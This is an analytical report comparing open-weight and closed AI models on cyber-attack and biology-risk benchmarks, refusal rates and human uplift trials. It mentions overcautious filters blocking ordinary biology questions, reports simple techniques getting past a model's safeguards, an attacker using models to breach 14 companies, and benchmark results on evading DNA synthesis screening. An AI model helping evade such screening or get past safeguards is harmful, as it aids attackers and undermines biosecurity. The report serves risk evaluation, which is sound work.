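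Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 gives some support to Saxe's concern. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and concluded that its release significantly increases what malicious actors can do. They acknowledge that defenders can use the same capabilities. Their conclusion, like Saxe's argument, is a judgment about what attackers could do, so it could be right even if Lambert is also right about what attackers had visibly done.

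### What attackers have used

Black October provides less evidence about open-weight models than the timing of Lambert's article might suggest. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that two groups discovered PHP2Shell: the security firm Calif, using OpenAI's frontier models, and Google's subsidiary Wiz, using in-house models. Both were defenders and reported the flaws so that the PHP developers could fix them.

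Cloudflare, which protects websites, then saw tens of thousands of attempts to use PHP2Shell in the first 45 minutes and eventually millions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. The PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack by 24 October. The UK took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, before anyone had confirmed a break-in.

Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes a campaign that caused confirmed damage within days, taking over more than 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research, the company that reported the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The account does not link the campaign to an open-weight model.

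Hacktron, a security company, thinks successful attacks were rare because a PHP2Shell exploit has to be adapted to each target. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports how well five models did this when given the same working exploit and asked to make it work on another, isolated server.

| Model | Result on the new target |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded in 6 hours 10 minutes |
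| GLM-5.3 | Worked on a local copy, but not on the remote target after more than 20 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Did not complete the first step |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Did not complete the first step |

The test covered only one target, and Hacktron builds its own exploits with frontier models, so the result needs repeating. It is still useful evidence because the open-weight models failed at the step needed to turn a public exploit into a successful attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than GLM-5.3, although Ament and colleagues had thought it might be stronger at this kind of work. Kimi may have done worse because Moonshot had removed cyber-related material from its training.

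Hacktron's other explanation is that stolen source code and customer data are hard to turn into money, and criminals risk prison. Better models change neither, so an attacker's ability can grow quickly without a matching rise in damage.

Criminals appear to be interested in open-weight models. In June, a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. He added that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware researchers had found in use were not very good.

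The best-documented case of a low-skilled attacker succeeding with AI involves closed models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The models did much of the technical work from vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage rules and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Uren argues that the same man could now get as much help from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on local hardware. That is plausible for simple attacks but untested, and Uren does not think open-weight models can yet run whole campaigns unaided.

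GPT-5.2 came out before OpenAI treated any model as High in cyber, so the attackers in these break-ins used a model below that threshold. GLM-5.3 fits the description of High, yet no public case links it to serious damage. A capability threshold describes what a model can do when a skilled person uses it, but the damage also depends on how many people want to attack, what they can earn from it and how quickly defenders install updates. A week after the PHP2Shell disclosure, the number of exposed vulnerable machines in Wiz's data had fallen by about 67%, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one.

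The lack of a public case is also weaker evidence for open-weight models than it would be for closed ones. Researchers learned about the 14 companies from a copy of the attacker's working files, which they obtained from a server he had compromised. A closed model's provider can also search its records for misuse, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, no provider has records to search, and investigators who find the damage may never learn which model helped cause it.

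## Cheaper models on biology tests

Open-weight models now score far above human experts on the main written tests of risky biology. On one of these tests they have caught up with GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026, though they still trail it on a test of rarer expertise. Published results don't show how long they took to match Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the first models to trigger the biological thresholds, because the scores for those two are missing or hard to use.

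There is less evidence on biology than on cyber. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2's cyber ability and safeguards in detail, but its report has no chapter on biology. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family was evaluated with all four of the approaches the paper recommends, and most were evaluated with none.

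### What the tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test focuses on this because exam questions show whether a model can recall facts, but much of laboratory work consists of interpreting an ambiguous result, often by eye, and deciding what to do next. People learn these skills from colleagues more than from textbooks. The original test has 322 questions, many with images, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three public benchmarks that developers use most for biological risk.

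SecureBio has three other written tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. World-Class Biology (WCB) contains research problems that only a few specialists could answer. Graders mark the free-form answers against a rubric.

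VCT, HPCT and MBCT questions list several statements, and a model must select every correct one and no others. This makes guessing nearly useless and turns small differences in knowledge into large differences in score. If a person judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, and a question has *k* statements:

*Chance of a fully correct answer = qᵏ*

If a question has six statements and a correct answer requires judging all of them correctly, someone who judges 77% of statements correctly will get 21% of questions right, and someone who judges 90% correctly will get 53%. These figures assume that the statements are independent, which they rarely are, but they help explain why expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties.

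Developers also use parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory research. The Future of Life Institute lists three of these parts among Google DeepMind's tests: ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols, and two sets on cloning and DNA sequences. OpenAI relied heavily on ProtocolQA when it judged gpt-oss to be below its High threshold.

In an agent task, a model uses software tools to produce a finished piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three such tasks: designing DNA fragments that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join, disguising a sequence from the safety screening that DNA suppliers use, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA.

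### Open-weight models on the written tests

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares open-weight models on SecureBio's tests. The company ran its own model, Beam, and twelve others three times on every question, without tools. SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, shortly before its release, with the filters on biological content switched off.

| Test | Expert reference | Best two open-weight models | GPT-5.5 | Same questions? |
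|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 56.4%, Inkling 1T 55.5% | 52.0% ± 0.3 | No |
| HPCT | 31% | Beam 61%, GLM-5.2 60.7% | 64.7% ± 0.2 | Probably not |
| MBCT | 33% | Kimi K3 59.3%, Qwen 3.8 Max 59% | 56.2% ± 0.5 | Probably |
| WCB | 14% | Kimi K3 47.9%, Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4% | 53.2% ± 0.6 | Probably, with different graders |

Reflection AI used the 107 text-only questions in a newer version of the VCT, while GPT-5.5's score is for the older version with images. The first row therefore can't show that GLM-5.2 is better at virology than GPT-5.5. The HPCT comparison has a similar problem, because Reflection AI used a version from July 2026, three months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5.

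MBCT allows the fairest comparison, since Reflection AI used a version from August 2025. Kimi K3 scored three points higher than GPT-5.5, but this is best read as a tie. With 200 questions, the choice of questions alone could move either score by about seven points. SecureBio's margins of error are so narrow that they can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same questions.

*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a test of refusals, notes that OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry. So about three months after GPT-5.5's release, an open-weight model equalled a High-rated model on questions about routine laboratory methods.

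On WCB, Kimi K3 scored five points below GPT-5.5 and eight below GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and scored 56.2%, excluding questions it refused. Some of this gap could come from the grading, because Reflection AI used three open-weight models to grade the answers. If the gap is real, open-weight models are closer to the frontier in routine methods than in rare expertise. Routine methods matter more for High and CB-1, which concern help to people with basic training, while rare expertise matters more for Critical and CB-2, which concern novel threats.

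The ranking among the open-weight models means little. Five of them scored between 60% and 61% on HPCT, which has only 100 questions and therefore a margin of error of nearly ten points.

Models that need much less hardware also beat the expert references. Reflection AI's comparison included gpt-oss-120b and Muse Glimmer, Meta's 30-billion-parameter model. Muse Glimmer therefore has published biology results, though not from Meta. Every model in the comparison scored at least 48.3% on HPCT and 43.2% on MBCT, so a model that fits on one gaming graphics card when compressed can answer more of these questions than the median expert. It may still be well behind the best models. The tests also allowed no tools, so the results don't measure how well it would do with a browser.

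Reflection AI's safety framework rates a model by how much it adds to what comparable open-weight models can already do, so high scores by those rivals make it easier to justify releasing Beam. If every developer used this rule, it would allow the series of small steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

### RAND, SaferAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

RAND's 2026 study supports the view that the gap is small. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says the open-weight models her team tested have abilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Her summary doesn't include model names or scores, so "quite comparable" could mean anything from a tie to a lag of several months.

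SaferAI, a safety non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2 in August 2026 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That estimate combines the two fields, so the lag in biology alone could be longer or shorter, though GLM-5.2's high score on text-only virology questions makes a short lag plausible.

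Researchers were already concerned about the biological abilities of widely available models in 2025. That July, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it assessed were in the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks, the middle of its three risk levels. It said that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the Shanghai assessment in February 2026.

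### Agent tasks in computational biology

ABC-Bench compares open and closed models under the same conditions. The table gives average scores in per cent with standard errors and excludes attempts that a model refused. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 are open-weight models.

| Model | Fragment design | Screening evasion | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 71 ± 5, over half refused | Over 90% refused | 93 ± 4 |
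| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 ± 1 | 39 ± 1 | 51 ± 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94 ± 3 | 78 ± 2 | 100 ± 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91 ± 2 | All refused | 73 ± 12 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76 ± 2 | 57 ± 2 | 57 ± 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75 ± 2 | 44 ± 2 | 73 ± 11 |
| Human experts | 33 ± 12 | 22 ± 7 | 20 ± 9 |

The two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored clearly below Gemini 3.1 Pro on all three tasks. They beat the expert averages by a wide margin, but those averages are misleading. On fragment design, Kimi K2.5 scored 75%, higher than 7 of the 12 experts, and Qwen3.5 scored 76%, higher than 11. The experts averaged only 33% on this task, so the seven lowest must have scored close to zero.

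The experts either did most of the task or failed almost completely. Liu and colleagues found programming errors in several submissions. They note that the test required experts to write code, when they would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand. Scoring above the average expert on this test therefore partly reflects better programming.

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with o4-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. The model wrote code for a routine DNA assembly, and the robot produced the right DNA in all three experiments. A person set up the equipment and passed error messages back to the model. A model can therefore automate a standard laboratory procedure even when its developer judges it to be below the threshold.

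Later open-weight models do better on fragment design. Reflection AI reports that GLM-5.2, Inkling 1T and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed the task in every scored attempt. This is a strong result because Reflection AI, unlike Liu and colleagues, gave no partial credit, but the set has only ten sequences.

Screening evasion remains harder. Kimi K3 had the best average among Reflection AI's 13 models, at 46.2%. Beam averaged 27.9%, or 51.6% when counting only the best of three attempts at each sequence. Cheap models make repeated attempts affordable, but a user would still have to recognise the best attempt, which would be hard for a novice without a laboratory to test it in.

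### Why the biological threshold lag cannot be computed

A threshold lag from Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent requires a test that a cheaper model has also taken.

ChatGPT agent has no usable score. Liu and colleagues cite the agent's system card as one of several that refer to ABC-Bench tasks, but they did not include the agent in their comparison. Scores from different companies' system cards can't substitute for one, even when the tests have the same name, because developers may use different versions, such as OpenAI's corrected ProtocolQA.

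ABC-Bench includes Opus 4, but the results are inconsistent across its three tasks. On fragment design, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25 points higher than Opus 4. Sonnet 4 is cheaper and came out on the same day, so the lag between the frontier model and a cheaper one would be zero on this task. But Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards only to Opus 4, which suggests that the task doesn't measure what Anthropic was worried about. Opus 4's score also covers less than half of its attempts, because it refused the rest.

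Opus 4 refused nearly everything on screening evasion. On the robot task, neither open-weight model reached Opus 4's score of 93%. Kimi K2.5 was 20 points behind, but the margin of error on that difference was about 23 points, so the result doesn't show whether it had caught up.

Refusals cause the same problem on the written tests. Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the HPCT and MBCT questions it answered, but SecureBio reports that Opus 4 refused over 90% of the HPCT and over half of the MBCT. If it refused hard questions more often than easy ones, those scores overstate its ability.

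These results therefore aren't enough to calculate the threshold lag for open-weight models in biology, but the MBCT scores give a rough upper limit on the lag for one test. If ChatGPT agent would have scored no higher than GPT-5.5, then Kimi K3 matched ChatGPT agent within a year of the agent's release. That assumption is reasonable but unconfirmed, particularly because web browsing could have raised ChatGPT agent's score.

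SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models around four months ahead of open ones, but doesn't specify that this gap applies to biology. The cyber estimates of four to seven months can't be used for biology either, because the two fields depend on different skills.

SecureBio's public dashboard may allow a better calculation. SecureBio says it covers nine companies' models over more than three years, all tested in the same way. The calculation would need scores for both reference models with their refusals removed.

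### Whether the tests are near their ceiling

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored about 61% on VCT in SecureBio's December report, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The tested version lacked the usual biological classifiers, and SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer.

Scores on VCT still have room to rise. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% when the test came out in April 2025, ahead of 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% a year later. The best score is now about 61%, up about 17 points in 19 months. The practical ceiling is probably lower than 100%, because experts may disagree about some answers, but scores have not levelled off.

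GPT-5.5 had already beaten every expert who took VCT, so ranking newer models against those experts can't show further improvement. "Outperforms experts" now describes both GPT-6.2 Astra and open-weight models that may be well behind it.

Models may be closer to the practical ceiling on HPCT than their scores suggest. The five leading open-weight models scored within a point of one another, just above 60%, and Meta's closed Muse Spark scored 60.9%. GPT-5.5 was about four points higher. It could be a coincidence that models from so many developers reached the same level, but the remaining questions may also be unusually hard or have disputable answers. If so, the small gap between open and closed models on this test would understate the real difference.

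ABC-Bench shows the clearest ceiling effect. Closed models reached perfect scores on fragment design and the robot task, and 11 of Reflection AI's 13 open-weight models solved every fragment-design problem at least once, so a tie on either task is weak evidence that two models are equally capable. SecureBio has since used a harder version of screening evasion, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% and GPT-6 Astra 72.8% with their safeguards removed. It also added ReproBAIT, in which a model must rebuild published biological AI tools from their papers. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 78% to 107% of the published performance.

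High scores can also come from training data that contains similar questions, or from shortcuts in the questions themselves, rather than from ability (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). SecureBio built the newer version of VCT to resist shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both versions, so shortcuts probably contributed little to its result.

SecureBio found no clear overall improvement in biological ability from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model gained about three points on VCT and improved slightly on HPCT, but did worse on MBCT and WCB. Cheaper models can catch up more easily when the frontier moves slowly. The cyber frontier, by contrast, jumped when Mythos Preview appeared.

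### How often the models refuse

Open and closed models differ more in their refusals than in their biological knowledge. SecureBio's BioTIER test is made up of 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless prompts that it should answer, for a total of 542.

| Model | High-risk prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed, November 2026) | About 99% | 56.7% |
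| Grok 4.7 (closed, November 2026) | About 80% | 97% to 99% |
| Muse Glimmer | 77.1% | At least 97.7% |
| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | At least 97.7% |
| Ten other open-weight models | 35.9% or less | At least 97.7% |

The closed models' scores come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), and the other models' scores come from Reflection AI. In an earlier round of tests, SecureBio found that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. The figures could differ because the models are newer or the graders are different.

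Opus 5.5, the strictest closed model, also frustrates legitimate users. In late October it answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing almost every dangerous one. Developers can adjust a closed model this way after release, and they can also fix flaws in it. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers off, refused only 2.1% of screening-evasion requests, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all.

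Nobody can update a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, and RAND found that removing such a model's safeguards takes little effort or money.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to share hazardous information, whereas filtering the training data aims to keep the model from learning it. The developer removes documents with hazardous biological detail from the training data and trains the model on the rest. If someone later removes the model's refusals, it still lacks that information, and they must supply it through further training or by giving the model documents to read.

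A controlled experiment suggests that filtering dangerous biology out of training data works, within limits. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. The models were very small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may work out more of what the filter removed.

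OpenAI's gpt-oss shows why the search tool matters. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the model's training data, but in its worst-case study, a web browser still helped raise the model's biology scores. OpenAI did not release an unfiltered version for comparison, so the study can't show how much better the model would have done without the filter.

Beam, whose HPCT score of 61% was the highest of the 13, had no such protection. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text, but did not try to remove this kind of knowledge. It plans to add filters for specific harms in future models.

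Choosing what to remove is difficult because most of biology is harmless and useful. BioTIER distinguishes between a narrow set of topics it would restrict, research that verified scientists should be able to reach, and ordinary biology. A filter limited to the first group would remove little that legitimate users need, but it would leave in the routine methods that MBCT tests.

Filtering also can't remove an ability that comes from reasoning. Liu and colleagues note that screening evasion has no published protocol, so there is no single document to filter out. Models scored lower on screening evasion than on tasks with well-documented methods, but several still did well by combining ordinary biology with programming.

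That problem is much greater in cyber, where attacks use the same programming skill that developers are trying to sell. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its cyber ability even though Moonshot filtered its training data. A model with a good grasp of how software works can infer much of what the removed documents contained.

Cyber skills are also easier to restore after filtering. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a developer can train a model on thousands of tasks and reinforce whatever succeeds. GLM-5.3's rapid gains came mostly from this kind of training. Checking an answer in biology can take days or weeks in a laboratory, so restoring a filtered model's biological knowledge depends much more on finding the right texts.

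## Whether biology scores mean real help to a novice

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 concern how much a model helps a person with limited training. A written test given only to the model doesn't measure that help, so researchers compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The few public trials of this kind have mixed results. Novices with models did far better on computer-based biology tasks. Their plans were better in one trial but not clearly better in another, and in a real laboratory they were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks.

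No published 2026 trial appears to have given one group an open-weight or low-cost model and measured its effect separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The Anthropic trial is still the best evidence on a cheaper model, because it tested Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Claude Opus 4, which costs five times as much.

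### Planning with a flagship and with a cheaper model

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
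| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Sonnet 4 added 17 points and Opus 4 added 38, so the cheaper model helped a little under half as much. The released version of Sonnet 4 may help more, because Anthropic tested an early version that was probably weaker. All the participants, including those who used Opus 4, made critical errors.

The groups were small, and Anthropic doesn't say what the ± figures represent. If they describe the spread among participants, the margin of error is about 12 points, well below the 21-point gap between the two models. If they are standard errors, the margin is about 33 points and the gap could be due to chance.

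Anthropic had decided in advance that a score up to 2.8 times the internet group's, or 70%, would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 came close enough to that limit that Anthropic could not rule out that it had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. The ratio is sensitive to how a few people scored without a model. If the internet group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been 3.15, above the limit.

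The same two models also took written and computer-based tests, which shows how well those tests predicted the result with people.

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 42% | 63% |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| First long virology task, five attempts | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | 0.635 | 0.720 |

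The two models tied on the knowledge questions, yet people wrote much better plans with Opus 4. Anthropic considers that question set unreliable because people graded it by hand. On the long tasks, in which a model has to produce a complete piece of work, the models ranked in the same order as in the trial. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that cheaper models may help people less than frontier models do if they tie on written questions but trail on agent tasks, as Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 did on ABC-Bench.

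Amazon ran a much larger planning trial and got a weaker result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes 527 non-experts who wrote attack plans in four fields, 139 of them in biology. One group used an unnamed pre-release model from the start, another had only internet search, and a third wrote a plan with search and revised it the next day with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were written or revised with the model.

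Amazon found no material uplift in biology. Only the radiological plans met its criteria, and the company says the model no longer met them when retested after extra training and better filters. To meet the criteria, the model had to improve both new and revised plans by at least a tenth of the scale, and both gains had to be statistically significant, so a smaller but real benefit in biology could have gone uncounted. But people who revised their plans had an extra day to work on them, which should have made a gain easier to find.

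Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases, above the 10% that Amazon had set as a warning sign. But the model did not make novices' plans materially better in this trial.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Neither company's participants had to carry out their plans. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which they call the largest and longest trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief.

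Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. Participants received safety training and goals but no protocols, and they had to work out which supplies to use. 77 randomly chosen participants had access to AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

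The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to finish.

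Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

If 20% of novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28% would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. That range includes no effect as well as more than a doubling of the success rate. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%.

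The interval is wide because the trial produced few successes. Only nine people completed the core sequence, and two more completions in the model group would have put that group ahead. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a moderate one.

There were also signs that the models helped participants make partial progress. More of the model group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and the group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In the DNA task, however, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model.

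The participants may have got less out of the models than a determined person would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though photographs can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

The available models included Opus 4, with its safety classifiers off, and the cheaper Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Participants could switch freely between models, so the trial can't show how much any one of them helped. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, helped fund the trial. It gave input on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure before the work began.

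### 57 novices at a computer

A trial published in the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect with models of the same generation. Its 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one coding task, either with models or with only the internet. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it.

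| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% when novices used models, so they gave about three and a half times as many right answers. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Novices with models also beat the expert averages on the first two tests in the table.

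That is a much bigger gain than the laboratory trial found, although the two ranges overlap slightly. At the low end of Zhang's interval, accuracy would rise about 2.4 times, and the top of the laboratory estimate is 2.62.

The most likely reason for the difference is that a model can do most of a computer task by itself. Novices could submit its answer, and the researchers found that responses often contained model-written text. On most tests, the best model working alone beat novices using models, so the people were often making the answers worse. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the model's instructions, notice what has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice.

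The participants also differed. Those who took the fragment-design task, which involves programming as well as biology, could already program. Laboratory participants who asked models for help with DNA fragments often got wrong answers and had no easy way to check them.

Models made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology. Everyone doing that task received the paper describing the method, so the internet group did not have to search for it. This suggests that much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding knowledge, and that a model helps less once a novice has the right document. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

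### What a matching score justifies

On a precautionary view of these trials, a cheaper model should be treated as High if it matches the scores of a model that its own developer treats as High. Matching scores leave the same doubt that led Anthropic and OpenAI to act as a precaution, and proving that a model helps novices takes a long time. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a co-author's account published by METR (2026). Developers released four frontier models while it was running. Companies used to help rule out danger by showing that their models scored below experts, but models now beat experts on most of these tests.

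Critics can reply that doubt about a model is not evidence that it helps anyone. The laboratory participants had access to Opus 4, the first model to trigger Anthropic's biological safeguards, and showed no significant gain in finished work. If Opus 4 gave them little help, a cheaper model that only matches it may not help much either. Whether two models match can also depend on the test. Judged on the 33 knowledge questions alone, Sonnet 4 would have needed the same safeguards as Opus 4, but the planning trial did not support that conclusion. Safeguards can also be too strict. The Hindustan Times reports that the safety filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions until an August 2026 update cut the false blocks by about 85%.

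This reply gets weaker as models improve, because the trial tested models from mid-2025. In the same month as the update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. Some open-weight models also now match GPT-5.5 on routine laboratory questions, and GPT-5.5 is newer and probably stronger than any model the novices used.

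The opposing view is that a lack of materials, skill and practice stops most people, however good a model's information is. Steph Guerra of RAND calls getting information from a model one small step on a long pathway. An attacker must still obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likewise calls the gap between what AI can do on a computer and physical laboratory work a significant constraint. The laboratory trial is the best evidence for this view, and it left out some barriers, since participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory.

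Those barriers may be lower than they look. Anthropic argued in a September 2025 post that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment are making materials less of an obstacle. Growing cells was supposed to depend on knowledge that people pick up from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices in the laboratory trial managed it with the internet alone.

The thresholds also don't require most novices to succeed. OpenAI defines its threshold as meaningful help compared with other tools. If a model raised the success rate from 1% to 2%, twice as many novices would succeed, which could matter a great deal for a pandemic agent even though nearly all of them would still fail. The laboratory trial was far too small to detect a change like that.

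On balance, a matching score is a good reason for precaution, especially when it comes from long tasks rather than knowledge questions, but it does not establish that a novice would get the help the threshold describes.

### A trial that would decide between them

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to replace the loose term "human uplift study" with a statement of which AI system they are testing, on what outcome, for which people and against what alternative. For this dispute, the trial would need four groups:

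- internet only
- a closed model that its developer treats as High
- an open-weight model with about the same written scores
- a model with much lower scores

All the models would need their refusals removed, and participants would need basic technical training and enough time to learn to use a model well. Judges who don't know which model each participant used would assess the participants' finished laboratory work, done with harmless materials.

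If both high-scoring models helped novices about equally and the low-scoring one did not help, scores would be a good guide to real help. If all four groups did about equally well, the barriers would matter more than the scores. If the closed model helped and the open-weight model did not, cheaper models would match the frontier on tests without being as useful.

If 6.6% of the internet group finished, as in 2025, the trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%. The 2025 trial had about 76 per group, enough to detect a rise of around 15 percentage points but not a doubling. Easier tasks or a longer trial would produce more successes and so require fewer people. Showing that two models help equally would take more people than showing that one of them helps at all.

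METR says that adding another model to a trial is fairly simple because most of the costs are fixed once researchers have recruited the participants. It proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between, but only for releases that a developer can reverse. That excludes models with published weights, so their developers would have to run the trial before release or decide whether to release the model based on the scores alone.
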